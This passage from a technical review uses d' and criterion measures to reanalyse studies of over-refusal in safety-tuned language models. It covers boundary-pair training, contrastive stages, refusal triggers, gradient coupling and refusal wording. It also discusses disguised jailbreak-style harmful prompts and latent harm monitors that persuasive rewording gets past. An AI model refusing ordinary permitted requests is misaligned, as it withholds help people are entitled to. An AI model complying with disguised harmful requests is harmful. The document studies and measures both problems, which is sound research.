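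The hit rates are also only estimates, because a response can be harmless without being a refusal. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) scored the same responses with LlamaGuard-3 and with a refusal classifier. Their models generally complied with more requests than they answered harmfully, and for the smallest model the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training. If the untrained Qwen3-8B refused only 61.5% of the harmful prompts and answered another 12% harmlessly, its d' was 2.35 from the start and did not fall. The fall in c would then be larger, about 2.7.

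The harmful and harmless prompts also come from different benchmarks. XSTest's prompts are single short questions, whereas WildJailbreak's harmful ones are often long role-play scenarios. A model could separate the two sets partly by length or style, so the d' of 2.35 may overstate how well it recognises harm. On the boundary pairs, the model given twelve passes of refusal-only training refused 95.6% of the harmful halves and 63.6% of the harmless ones, averaged over the two seeds. That gives a d' of only 1.36, which suggests that 2.35 is an overstatement. The paper has no score for the untrained model on these pairs, so we can't tell whether training raised or lowered d' there.

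Large safety gains don't have to come with this many false refusals. *ThinkSafe* (2026), whose method López-Ávila and colleagues started from, trained the same model on general harmful prompts. Its unsafe rates on the three general tests were 9.14%, 0.32% and 7.35%, and it refused just 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. *ThinkSafe* summarises safety as the plain average of these four figures, which fell from 19.57% to 4.50%. But this average can hide over-refusal. The refusal-only run would score 18.6%, slightly better than the untrained model's 20.2%, despite refusing three quarters of the safe prompts.

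### Harmful and harmless prompts from one benchmark

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) avoids the mismatch between benchmarks by using WildJailbreak, which contains both harmful prompts disguised with role-play or hypothetical framings and harmless prompts written in the same style. The researchers sampled 64 responses from Llama 3 8B to each of 5,000 harmful prompts and kept the prompts that sometimes drew a harmful response. They then trained the model to imitate its own safe responses to the hardest half of these prompts. In other runs, they alternated harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes that the model had answered.

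The d' and c in this table are again recomputations that treat every response not judged unsafe as a refusal.

| Llama 3 8B | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless look-alikes refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 1.96 | −0.22 |
| Hardest harmful prompts only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.05 | −1.51 |
| Hardest harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 1.66 | −0.81 |
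| Random harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 1.94 | −0.44 |

Training on harmful prompts alone lowered the criterion and apparently cut d' by almost half. Adding the harmless look-alikes reversed much of this, but even the best run only returned d' to its original value. That run gave fewer unsafe responses than the original model mainly because it refused more. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B did worse. Its d' fell from 1.90 to 1.01, and the harmless look-alikes raised it only to about 1.4.

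The original models may have given harmless answers to some harmful prompts, which would make their d' lower than these figures. But for Llama 3 8B, this would explain the whole drop only if it happened on more than a quarter of the harmful prompts. Fine-tuning alone does not explain the drop either. When Gupta and colleagues trained the 8B model on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, refusals of harmless look-alikes rose by 8 to 10 percentage points, compared with about 60 after training on the hardest harmful prompts.

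### Training on boundary pairs

López-Ávila and colleagues got a better result by adding the harmless halves of boundary pairs to the training data. They used a generator to turn harmful training prompts into pairs, and used the original Qwen3-8B to answer the harmless halves. They trained on about 5,000 of these harmless prompts, with the loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. They compared a run that included these prompts with one that did not. Both runs used single-attempt refusal data and four passes.

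On the held-out pairs, refusals of harmless prompts were 32.94% in the run without them and 4.16% in the run with them. Refusals of harmful prompts were 91.88% and 87.72%. WildGuard counted refusals on both sides, so no estimate of the hit rate is necessary. For the run without the harmless halves, z(H) is 1.40 and z(F) is −0.44, so

d' = 1.40 + 0.44 = 1.84

c = −(1.40 − 0.44)/2 = −0.48

For the run with them, z(H) is 1.16 and z(F) is −1.73, so

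d' = 1.16 + 1.73 = 2.89

c = −(1.16 − 1.73)/2 = +0.29

With the extra data, the model discriminates much better and also needs more evidence before it refuses. The results on harmful prompts alone would suggest only that it had become slightly less safe. A change in the criterion alone could not have produced these rates, because if d' had stayed at 1.84, cutting false refusals to 4.16% would have reduced correct refusals to about 54%.

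The paper gives no confidence intervals, but with 1,539 prompts on each side the sampling error in the difference between the two d' values is only about 0.1. Random seeds also matter little, since the false-refusal rate on the pairs never differed by more than 6.5 percentage points between seeds in the recipes that the team ran twice.

The team repeated the comparison after twelve passes with a different recipe, which used Graft and general harmless data. This comparison also included a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The d' and c values are again recomputed.

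| | Harmful halves refused (H) | Harmless halves refused (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without boundary data | 90.6% | 53.0% | 1.24 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B, with boundary data | 87.8% | 4.6% | 2.85 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek distill, without boundary data | 85.3% | 82.0% | 0.13 | −0.98 |
| DeepSeek distill, with boundary data | 81.0% | 28.7% | 1.44 | −0.16 |

Without boundary data, the DeepSeek model had learned to refuse political requests with almost no regard for what they asked.

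The improvement did not extend beyond politics. In this comparison, Qwen3-8B refused 13.2% of XSTest's safe prompts with or without the boundary data, and its average unsafe rate on the general tests fell only from 18.5% to 18.2%. Changing the general harmless data helped more on XSTest. Replacing another model's answers with Qwen3-8B's own reduced refusals from 15.2% to 5.2% in the single-attempt run, although unsafe responses rose modestly.

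These comparisons are all between trained models, so they show that boundary data leads to better discrimination than the same training without it, but not how either model compares with the original Qwen3-8B. The original refused only 13.2% of the harmful political prompts from which the team built the held-out pairs, and the paper doesn't report how it responded to the harmless prompts in those pairs.

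The same generator wrote the training and test pairs, though from separate sets of prompts, and the team has not finished checking for near-duplicates. In the two pairs the paper prints, the harmless prompt is a question and the harmful one is an instruction to argue for something. If most pairs follow this pattern, a model could score well by learning to refuse instructions and answer questions, without recognising manipulation. The team has built a similar dataset about religion but has not yet tested a model on it, so the evidence comes from one main model and one topic.

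## Why do the two kinds of refusal rise together, and what separates them?

In most of the training runs described so far, refusals of harmless requests rose along with refusals of harmful ones, although nobody had trained the models to refuse anything harmless. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* attributes this to a similarity between the two kinds of prompt already in the model before safety training. Other researchers blame harmless phrases in the harmful training examples, the directions in which those examples move the model's parameters, or the stock wording of the refusals. Each explanation comes with a remedy, so we can check whether it raises d' or only c.

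### How training on one prompt changes another

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that makes it refuse one prompt can make it refuse others too. Let g(x) be the gradient of log p(refusal | x), which is the direction of parameter change that makes refusal of prompt x more likely fastest. A training step on a harmful prompt x moves the parameters by ηg(x), where η is the learning rate. For another prompt x′, the effect is approximately

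Δ log p(refusal | x′) ≈ η g(x′) · g(x)

The dot product g(x′) · g(x) is large when the same parameter changes make both refusals more likely. Suppose it is 80% of g(x) · g(x). A step that raises the log-probability of refusing the harmful prompt x by 0.10 then raises the log-probability of refusing x′ by 0.08, even if x′ is harmless.

The formula in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* is a product of three factors. One, called K, compares how the model's outputs for the two prompts respond to its parameters. The other two depend on the model's current predictions for x′ and on the response it is learning to give to x. The paper simplifies this by treating the change for x′ as proportional to K alone. The analysis is also limited to the first token of the response, which largely determines whether the rest will be a refusal.

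To estimate K, the researchers used 25 harmful prompts and 25 harmless prompts that sound harmful, all from XSTest, and 25 ordinary prompts from Alpaca. They then gave the model standard safety training on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The similarity between the harmful prompts and the harmless ones that sound harmful started high and stayed roughly constant during training. Every step that taught the model to refuse the former therefore also made it more likely to refuse the latter.

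Such a shift lowers c, and it raises d' only if the evidence for refusal grows more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

Refusal can also spread to prompts that don't sound harmful. The researchers tracked the total probability that a model gave to a list of stock refusals. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, this probability reached about 10% for the prompt "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms" in the early and middle stages of training, and it also rose sharply across 300 ordinary prompts. In the two larger models they tested, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, it fluctuated only slightly for the hurricane prompt, so this wider spread may be mostly a problem of small models.

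### Pushing the two groups apart first

If the similarity exists before safety training and ordinary training does not change it, it makes sense to reduce it beforehand. The researchers added a short contrastive stage, which trains a model to represent two groups of examples differently. They used the 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts from another dataset, and compared the model's activations for these prompts at a middle layer. The loss penalises two prompts from different groups if the cosine similarity of their activations is above 0.25, and two from the same group if it is below 0.75. The pairs furthest past these thresholds get the largest penalties. The later layers stay frozen during this stage, and ordinary safety training follows.

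The table compares this method with ordinary safety training and with the simpler remedy of adding the 250 XSTest prompts and suitable answers to the ordinary training data. The harmless test prompts come from OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but aren't. As in the earlier estimates, safe responses to harmful prompts count as refusals.

| | Harmful prompts refused (H) | Harmless prompts refused (F) | d' | c |
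|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary training | 72% | 28% | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| with XSTest prompts added | 77% | 31% | 1.23 | −0.12 |
| with contrastive stage | 81% | 17% | 1.83 | +0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training | 95% | 66% | 1.23 | −1.03 |
| with XSTest prompts added | 95% | 47% | 1.72 | −0.78 |
| with contrastive stage | 94% | 29% | 2.11 | −0.50 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, ordinary training | 93% | 41% | 1.70 | −0.62 |
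| with XSTest prompts added | 91% | 41% | 1.57 | −0.56 |
| with contrastive stage | 91% | 15% | 2.38 | −0.15 |

For LLaMA-3-8B, compliance with harmless prompts rises from 59% to 85%, while safe responses to harmful ones fall from 93% to 91%, so d' rises from 1.70 to 2.38. A higher criterion alone could not have produced this change, because with d' still at 1.70, cutting false refusals to 15% would have reduced safe responses to harmful prompts to about 75%.

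OR-Bench is a favourable test for LLaMA-3-8B, though. The model's d' rises only from 2.51 to 2.62 on PHTest, another set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and from 2.70 to 2.75 on a third set, OKTest. The two Qwen models improve by at least 0.3 on each of the four test sets not used in training. The contrastive stage used all of XSTest's safe prompts, so the models' high compliance on it (93% to 98%) is not evidence that the method generalises.

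The contrastive stage takes less than a minute but can make a model worse at other tasks. LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy fell from 45% to 39% on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, and from 56% to 51% on the harder ARC science questions. Qwen2.5-7B lost three points on OpenBookQA but gained eight on ARC. When GPT-4o-mini compared answers to everyday instructions, it chose those from the model with the contrastive stage 46% of the time for both larger models and 52% for the smallest. Increasing the training from three passes to five lowered the smallest model's figure from 52% to 44%.

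The paper also gives a proof that pushing activations apart reduces the similarity of the gradients, but one step wrongly assumes that the product of two gradients' lengths is no larger than their dot product. The dot product is never the larger of the two, and for perpendicular gradients it is zero however long they are. The direct measurements are better evidence. After the contrastive stage, the similarity between harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful was much lower, although that stage had trained on the harmless prompts used in the measurement.

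### Harmless phrases in harmful examples

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* looks for the source of the similarity in the training data. Harmful requests usually contain much harmless material. One training example asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. A model that learns to refuse it may also learn to refuse requests about filing cabinets, documents and offices. The paper calls these harmless cues refusal triggers.

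To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to keep only their harmless content. The filing-cabinet example became a request for the steps to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". GPT-4o then wrote three more versions, each less like the original. The first kept all the content but changed the wording, the second could drop one element, and the third could drop any number. The table shows the share of these harmless prompts that two models refused.

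| | Llama 3, before training | Llama 3, after training | Llama 2, before training | Llama 2, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewrite | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Reworded | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

The Llama 3 model was a version already modified to remove its refusals. Rewording made almost no difference, but dropping several elements reduced refusals considerably. The models therefore seem to have learned to refuse particular subjects and actions more than particular words.

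The remedy is to train on helpful answers to the harmless rewrites. The researchers compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions as the harmless part of the training data. They scored both kinds of refusal by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so here the hit rate does count refusals. The next table uses JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful requests and a matching set of harmless ones. The table's d' and c values include the log-linear correction.

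| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | 20% | 10% | 0.43 | +1.05 |
| fine-tuned with Alpaca | 100% | 96% | 0.88 | −2.14 |
| fine-tuned with harmless rewrites | 97% | 56% | 1.67 | −0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, before training | 22% | 6% | 0.76 | +1.14 |
| fine-tuned with Alpaca | 100% | 90% | 1.32 | −1.92 |
| fine-tuned with harmless rewrites | 99% | 75% | 1.51 | −1.42 |

With Alpaca as the harmless data, c fell by about 3 in both models, and this shift accounts for most of the apparent safety gain. The harmless rewrites reversed part of the shift. They may also have improved discrimination, but with 100 prompts on each side and hit rates so close to 100%, the differences in d' are too uncertain to tell.

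A second comparison gives better evidence. The researchers trained the same Llama 3 model on harmless examples made from the less similar versions. As the harmless examples became less like the harmful ones, refusals of everyday requests from the Koala set rose from 21% to 55% and then 60%. Harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench, a larger test, fell from 8.0% to 3.5%, then rose slightly to 4.2%. The paper describes this as a trade-off between safety and over-refusal, but d' also fell, from 2.21 to 1.70 and then 1.46. Harmless examples close to the harmful ones gave both better discrimination and a higher criterion.

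Gains this large may not carry over to ordinary safety training, because few safety-trained models refuse harmless requests as often as the Alpaca-trained ones did. The Llama 3 model trained with Alpaca refused 96% of a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 1% for the one trained with harmless rewrites.

### Shared directions in the gradients

A model may go on refusing harmless prompts even when its training data include many of them with helpful answers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, ask why the correct answers don't prevent this. Their explanation adds a competitor to the formula above. For a harmless prompt x, they define the margin by which the model prefers to refuse:

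m(x) = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x)

Let ḡ be the average gradient from the harmful training examples. A step along ḡ changes the margin by approximately

Δm(x) ≈ η [g_refuse(x) − g_help(x)] · ḡ

where g_refuse(x) is the gradient that would make refusal of x more likely and g_help(x) the one that would make the helpful answer more likely. The margin grows whenever ḡ resembles the first more than the second. Chen and colleagues call this imbalanced gradient coupling.

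The researchers tested the theory on 200 harmless prompts that three chat models had not trained on. A condition that guarantees a growing margin, for small enough steps, held for 70% to 84% of the prompts, depending on the model and the stage of training. But the predicted changes correlated only weakly to moderately with the actual ones (0.24 to 0.37). The theory therefore gets the direction of change right for most prompts but explains little of its size. The researchers also say that coupling need not be the only cause of over-refusal.

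They also found that the gradients from harmful examples point in much the same directions. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the ten strongest directions accounted for 78% of the gradients' total squared length. This might happen because refusals are worded alike, so as a control, the team paired ordinary harmless prompts with the same refusals. The ten strongest directions then accounted for 57%, compared with 29% when the same prompts had helpful answers. The shared wording thus explains a large part of the concentration, and the harmful prompts add more.

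They also observed that, in two-dimensional plots of the activations, harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful formed separate groups at layer 13 of 32 and overlapped increasingly in later layers. This is weaker evidence, because groups that overlap in two dimensions can still be far apart in the thousands of dimensions that a model uses.

Chen and colleagues combine two remedies in a method called GOAL. During training, it removes from the gradient of each harmful-sounding harmless example the part that lies along the ten strongest harmful directions:

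g̃ = g − Pg

where P projects onto those directions. GOAL also adds a contrastive loss, applied at the last layer. The training set has 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 that only sound harmful. The team compared GOAL with plain fine-tuning on the same 500 examples and with their own retraining of the contrastive stage from *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. I have recomputed d' and c from safe responses to 516 harmful prompts and compliance with 1,269 held-out harmless ones from OR-Bench.

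| | Gemma-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model before training | d' 2.27, c −0.82 | d' 2.27, c −1.76 | d' 2.05, c −1.87 |
| Plain fine-tuning | d' 2.19, c −0.89 | d' 2.44, c −0.81 | d' 3.12, c −1.33 |
| Contrastive stage | d' 2.01, c −0.67 | d' 2.43, c −0.60 | d' 2.33, c −0.86 |
| GOAL | d' 2.80, c −0.87 | d' 2.95, c −0.74 | d' 3.51, c −1.14 |

GOAL has the highest d' for all three models. Hit rates are close to 100%, so a few responses can change some of these values considerably. Llama-2-13B gave one unsafe response out of 516 after plain fine-tuning and 11 after the contrastive stage, and the ten additional responses account for its entire apparent loss of discrimination. GOAL's advantage over plain fine-tuning is more reliable, because its lower false-alarm rates would have raised d' by 0.3 to 0.4 in each model even if the hit rates had been identical.

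On Llama-2-7B, removing the shared directions and adding the contrastive loss each gave a d' of 2.65 when used alone. The training examples affect the refusal margin more than the projection does. On harmless prompts, plain fine-tuning lowered Llama-2-7B's average margin from 0.215 to −0.093, and the projection lowered it only slightly more, to −0.118. In the other two models, plain fine-tuning also had at least five times the effect of the projection.

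### The wording of the refusals

The control experiment with identical refusals suggests that part of the problem is what the model learns to say. *Refuse without Refusal* tests this by keeping the harmful training prompts the same and changing only the responses. The earlier comparison of Llama 3.1 8B trained with and without the stock refusal was part of this test, and further variants help explain its result. The table shows the share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests, from XSTest and OKTest combined, that the model fully answered.

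| Training response to harmful prompts | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 40% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 45% |
| Stock refusal alone | 46% |
| One of 15 differently worded refusals, then reasons | 55% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 56% |
| Reasons alone | 65% |
| First sentence of the reasons alone | 69% |

In every case, the model complied with no more than 3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test. The second row is the most surprising, because "Thank you for asking!" has nothing to do with refusing, yet it did nearly as much damage as an apology. This is probably because the phrase opened every response to a harmful prompt and no others, so the model could learn when to produce it from superficial features of the prompt. Response length can't explain the damage, since the single sentences in the last row were about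 as long as the stock refusals.

A further experiment paired stock refusals with particular words. The researchers trained five versions of the model, one for each of the words *drug*, *kill*, *money*, *steal* and *shoot*. In each version's training data, the 51 or so harmful prompts containing its word were answered with stock refusals, and the other harmful prompts with reasons alone. The *steal* version then answered 52% of harmless requests containing that word, compared with 64% for the model trained on reasons alone. For *shoot*, the figures were 72% and 88%. With only 50 test requests per word, the smaller differences are unreliable, but the same pattern appeared in three other models.

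More safety data can make the problem worse if the responses are all alike. When the researchers increased the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048, the Llama model trained on stock refusals alone went from answering 46% of the harmless requests to 18%. The one trained on reasons alone stayed at about 66%. (The corresponding Gemma and Qwen models did become more conservative, but by much less than with stock refusals.)

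The paper's four tests of disguised harmful requests better show whether discrimination improved in general, because the models are further from the ceiling on them. In all four models, dropping the stock refusal left average compliance with these requests almost unchanged and raised the share of harmless requests answered by 20 to 25 percentage points. By my calculation, d' rises by 0.6 to 0.7 in every model. The result for Mistral-7B is less favourable on direct harmful requests. Its compliance with AdvBench rose from 1% to 4%, so d' rose only from 2.38 to 2.46, while c rose from −1.14 to −0.52.

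### Where the explanations agree and compete

In all four explanations, over-refusal is a failure of generalisation, in which a model learns to refuse harmful prompts and then refuses whatever is similar to them. The explanations are largely compatible. A harmless phrase shared by two prompts can make their gradients similar, and a stock refusal can make the gradients of all harmful examples point the same way. The keyword experiment combines both, since it attached the refusal to a word and the model then refused harmless requests containing that word.

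The two explanations differ on how much is already settled before safety training begins. Similarity between prompts can't be the whole cause, because *Refuse without Refusal* cut false refusals from 60% to 35% by changing the responses while keeping the prompts the same. This result is consistent with the full formula in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, which includes a factor for the target response, but it contradicts the simplified version that omits that factor. The wording of the responses can't be the whole cause either, because more than a third of the harmless requests were still refused, and because harmful prompts produced more concentrated gradients than ordinary prompts even when both were paired with the same refusals.

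The papers also give conflicting evidence on the simplest remedy, which is to add harmless prompts that sound harmful to the training data. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, this clearly helped only Qwen2.5-7B, and the three models still refused 16% to 26% of the XSTest prompts they had trained on. The remedy worked much better in the experiments with harmless rewrites, and better still with the boundary pairs on political manipulation. The difference may be due to quantity, since the XSTest prompts made up only about 1% of the training data, while Chen and colleagues used 20%. It may also depend on how closely the harmless prompts match the harmful ones. The results with harmless rewrites support the second explanation, because 248 close matches helped more than 22,000 ordinary instructions.

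The same remedy can raise d' in one setting and shift only c in another. The contrastive stage improved discrimination in models with no previous safety training. When Chen and colleagues applied it to chat models that already refused often, those models answered more harmless requests than after plain fine-tuning but also gave more unsafe responses. For Llama-2-7B, the two methods' d' values were within 0.02 of each other, and only c differed. The gain has therefore yet to be reproduced on models that have already had safety training. This doesn't refute the original result, because the two teams used different data and researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own.

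Plain fine-tuning with harmless examples also mostly moved the criterion of Llama-2-7B, raising c by 0.95 and d' by only 0.17. Making the reasons in the training responses more specific is another remedy that works mainly through c. *Refuse without Refusal* compared reasons that name the requested action, such as counterfeiting money, with reasons that refer only to "this kind of behavior". With the specific reasons, Llama 3.1 8B answered 75% of harmless requests instead of 63%. Its compliance with harmful requests also rose slightly, from 3% to 4% on AdvBench and from 2% to 5% on a second test. Across the four models, d' rose by about 0.15 on average on AdvBench and not at all on the second test. A developer whose model refuses too much may still want this change, but could expect much the same result from any other method of raising c.

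## Can a model tell harmful from harmless better than its refusals show?

The d' values in these training experiments measure behaviour, based on how many harmful and harmless requests a model refused. A model may also distinguish the two in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, without making full use of the distinction when it responds. Researchers usually measure this internal discrimination by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations at one layer to predict whether the request is harmful.

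Fine-tuning could improve discrimination in a model's refusals without improving it in its activations, or the reverse. Refusals might follow the activations more closely even though the activations separate harmful from harmless requests no better than before. Or the activations might separate the requests better while the model still answers all of them.

A model's activations distinguish harmful from harmless prompts at least as well as its refusals do on the same prompts, because the model computes its refusals from those activations. A probe trained on the activations may still do worse than the refusals, since it is far simpler than the rest of the model, but that means only that the probe is poor. A probe shows that refusals leave information unused only if it catches more harmful requests than the refusals do at the same false-alarm rate.

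### A harmfulness signal and a refusal signal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a chat model's activations strongly affects whether the model refuses a request. Researchers find this refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Adding it to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. Because the direction is calculated from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, many researchers assumed that it also represents harmfulness.

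In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which also includes formatting added by the chat software. At the end of the instruction, harmful prompts that the model had answered lay closer to other harmful prompts, and harmless prompts it had refused lay closer to other harmless ones. At the end of the whole prompt, these mistakes lay closer to prompts that had received the same response. The first position therefore seems to carry mainly information about harmfulness, and the second mainly information about whether the model will refuse. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

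Pushing along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request. To tell their effects apart, the team asked the model whether the request could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as making a cake, the model normally answers "No". A push along the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while a push along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

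The second half of this result, the unchanged "No", is poor evidence that the model's judgement stayed the same. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers explained that they had designed the test so that the two directions would lead to opposite answers. But if the refusal direction promotes negative words in general, it will produce "No" whatever the model's judgement. The bomb-making example in Zhao and colleagues' slides suggests that it does. There, the refusal direction changes a correct "Certainly" to "No", although the model is very unlikely to have come to regard bombs as harmless. The test does show that the two directions have different effects.

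Attempts to reproduce the first half have had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers by pushing along a harmfulness direction. The same method reversed 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, but none in a stricter test that compared the push with random pushes of equal size. What such directions represent is also uncertain. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found that the direction depends on how researchers extract it and need not be the feature the model uses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the instruction's last token explained the readings along the harmfulness direction in 71 of 75 training runs.

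### Do the two signals correspond to evidence and criterion?

It is tempting to treat the harmfulness signal as the evidence and the refusal signal as the result of comparing it with a criterion. A simple model shows what this would imply. Let h be the harmfulness signal for a request, measured in its own standard deviations, and let the refusal signal be

r = h + b + e

where b is the same for every request and e varies from request to request for reasons unrelated to harm. The model refuses when r exceeds a fixed value. If the internal discrimination is D and e has a standard deviation of s, then

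behavioural d' = D / √(1 + s²)

Changing b moves only the criterion. Reducing s raises behavioural d' even though the model recognises harm no better. With D = 3, for example, cutting s from 1 to 0.5 raises behavioural d' from 2.1 to 2.7.

The correspondence is only partial because the refusal signal contains unrelated variation as well as a criterion. Zhao and colleagues found that some disguised harmful requests lower the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal high. A higher criterion can't explain this because it would apply to all requests, so the change belongs in e. Other disguises lower the harmfulness signal itself, which reduces the evidence.

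Refusal rates alone can't distinguish the two signals either, because adding the same amount to h for every request increases refusals of harmful and harmless requests exactly as adding it to b does. The inoculation games had the same ambiguity.

Models also differ in what information their refusals depend on. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests and measured how much refusals and moral judgements changed. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, moral judgements depended on a broad range of moral content, while refusals depended on little of it beyond a single harm signal. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals depended on the broad range about as much as moral judgements did.

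### Does the harmfulness signal catch more than refusals do?

Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a detector that classifies a request by whether its activations lie closer to those of harmful or harmless prompts. They mainly compare it with Llama Guard 3, a dedicated classifier. They report that Latent Guard detected 75% of the harmful requests that had got past Qwen2 through persuasive wording, while Llama Guard 3 detected 17.8%.

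This result gives a hit rate but no false-alarm rate. The test includes only requests that the model had failed to refuse, so the refusals' hit rate on it is zero by construction. Any detector whose mistakes differ from the model's would seem to tell harmful from harmless better than the refusals do.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) makes the fairer comparison by setting Latent Guard's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate as the model's refusals. On a set of reworded requests, the median model refused 32.1% of harmful ones and 4.5% of harmless ones, while Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful ones. These rates correspond to a d' of about 1.2 for the refusals and 1.0 for Latent Guard. Latent Guard did worse than refusals in 13 models and better in none.

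The same paper tested Latent Guard on harmful and harmless requests disguised in the same ways. At its published threshold, it flagged harmful requests only 4 to 22 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Probes trained for the task did somewhat better than a classifier that counted words, but no better than classifiers using general-purpose numerical summaries of the sentences. Even when a probe does well, it may therefore be using information that is easy to get from the text without the model.

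Probes can still be useful as monitors that need little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for instance, describes linear probes that check a model's output for harmful content as the model writes it. But the matched comparison does not support the idea that Latent Guard reveals better discrimination than the refusals show.

### Predicting refusals

Gondil had models predict their own refusals, and d' ranged from 2.40 for GPT-5.2 to 3.51 for Claude Sonnet 4. These values measure how well a model predicts whether it will refuse a request, not how well it recognizes that a request is harmful. A model that refused every request containing the word "kill", and predicted this correctly, would get an excellent score despite refusing questions about how to kill a computer process.

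The predictions were less accurate near the boundary between refusing and answering. Gondil grouped the requests by how often each model refused them across different wordings. d' was between 1.5 and 2.8 for requests that a model nearly always refused or nearly always answered, and between 0.5 and 2.1 for those it refused 20–40% or 60–80% of the time. GPT-5.2's d' fell from 1.78 on requests it nearly always answered to 0.51 on those it usually answered. Some decline is unavoidable, because inconsistent behaviour is harder to predict.

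The models mispredicted their own refusals most often on requests that Gondil had labelled "likely harmful", which they refused 57% of the time. They usually erred by predicting a refusal and then answering. Gondil suggests that the models needed more evidence to refuse than to predict a refusal, which would be a difference in criterion, not discrimination.

### What does fine-tuning add?

If fine-tuning taught models to recognise harm, probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations) should distinguish malicious from ordinary prompts much better after it than before. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, tested this on models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Beyond the first few layers, the probes were over 95% accurate, and they did about equally well on chat models and on base models, which have had only pretraining.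 If the error rate is the same for both kinds of prompt, 95% accuracy corresponds to a d' of 3.3.

Fine-tuning changes behaviour much more. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21 of 100 harmful requests and 1 of 100 harmless ones. A version with supervised fine-tuning refused 99 of the harmful requests and 1 of the harmless ones. With the log-linear correction, d' rises from 1.4 to 4.3 and c falls from +1.5 to 0. Fine-tuning improved behavioural discrimination here, apparently by connecting refusal to a distinction that base models already represent. Du and colleagues also found that the refusal directions before and after fine-tuning had little in common.

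Both experiments used easy prompts, though. The harmful ones came from standard safety tests and the harmless ones were ordinary requests, so many could be separated by subject and vocabulary alone. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) likewise found that base models separated harmful prompts at least as well as their fine-tuned versions did, on a test whose harmful prompts use very similar language.

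*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used XSTest, whose prompts are more closely matched. It tested each probe on types of prompt that the probe had not been trained on. The table converts the reported areas under the ROC curve to d'.

| | Base model, own probe | Instruction-tuned model, base model's probe | Instruction-tuned model, own probe |
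|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.65 | 1.61 | 1.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.88 | 2.04 | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.80 | 2.05 | 2.34 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.10 | 2.18 | 2.30 |

Most of the separation between harmful and harmless existed before fine-tuning. A probe trained on the base model worked about as well or better on the tuned one. Probes trained on the tuned models had a d' 0.15 to 0.54 higher than the base models' probes, so fine-tuning may have added some ability to recognise harm. But instruction tuning includes much more than safety training, so we can't attribute the gain to safety examples. For comparison, the best classifier given only the text had a d' of 0.86.

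The signal in the base models is far from perfect and partly reflects whether a prompt sounds harmful. When Tsatsos tested the same probes on OR-Bench, they flagged 59–81% of toxic prompts but also 29–42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. A model that learned to refuse exactly when this signal was high would therefore still over-refuse.

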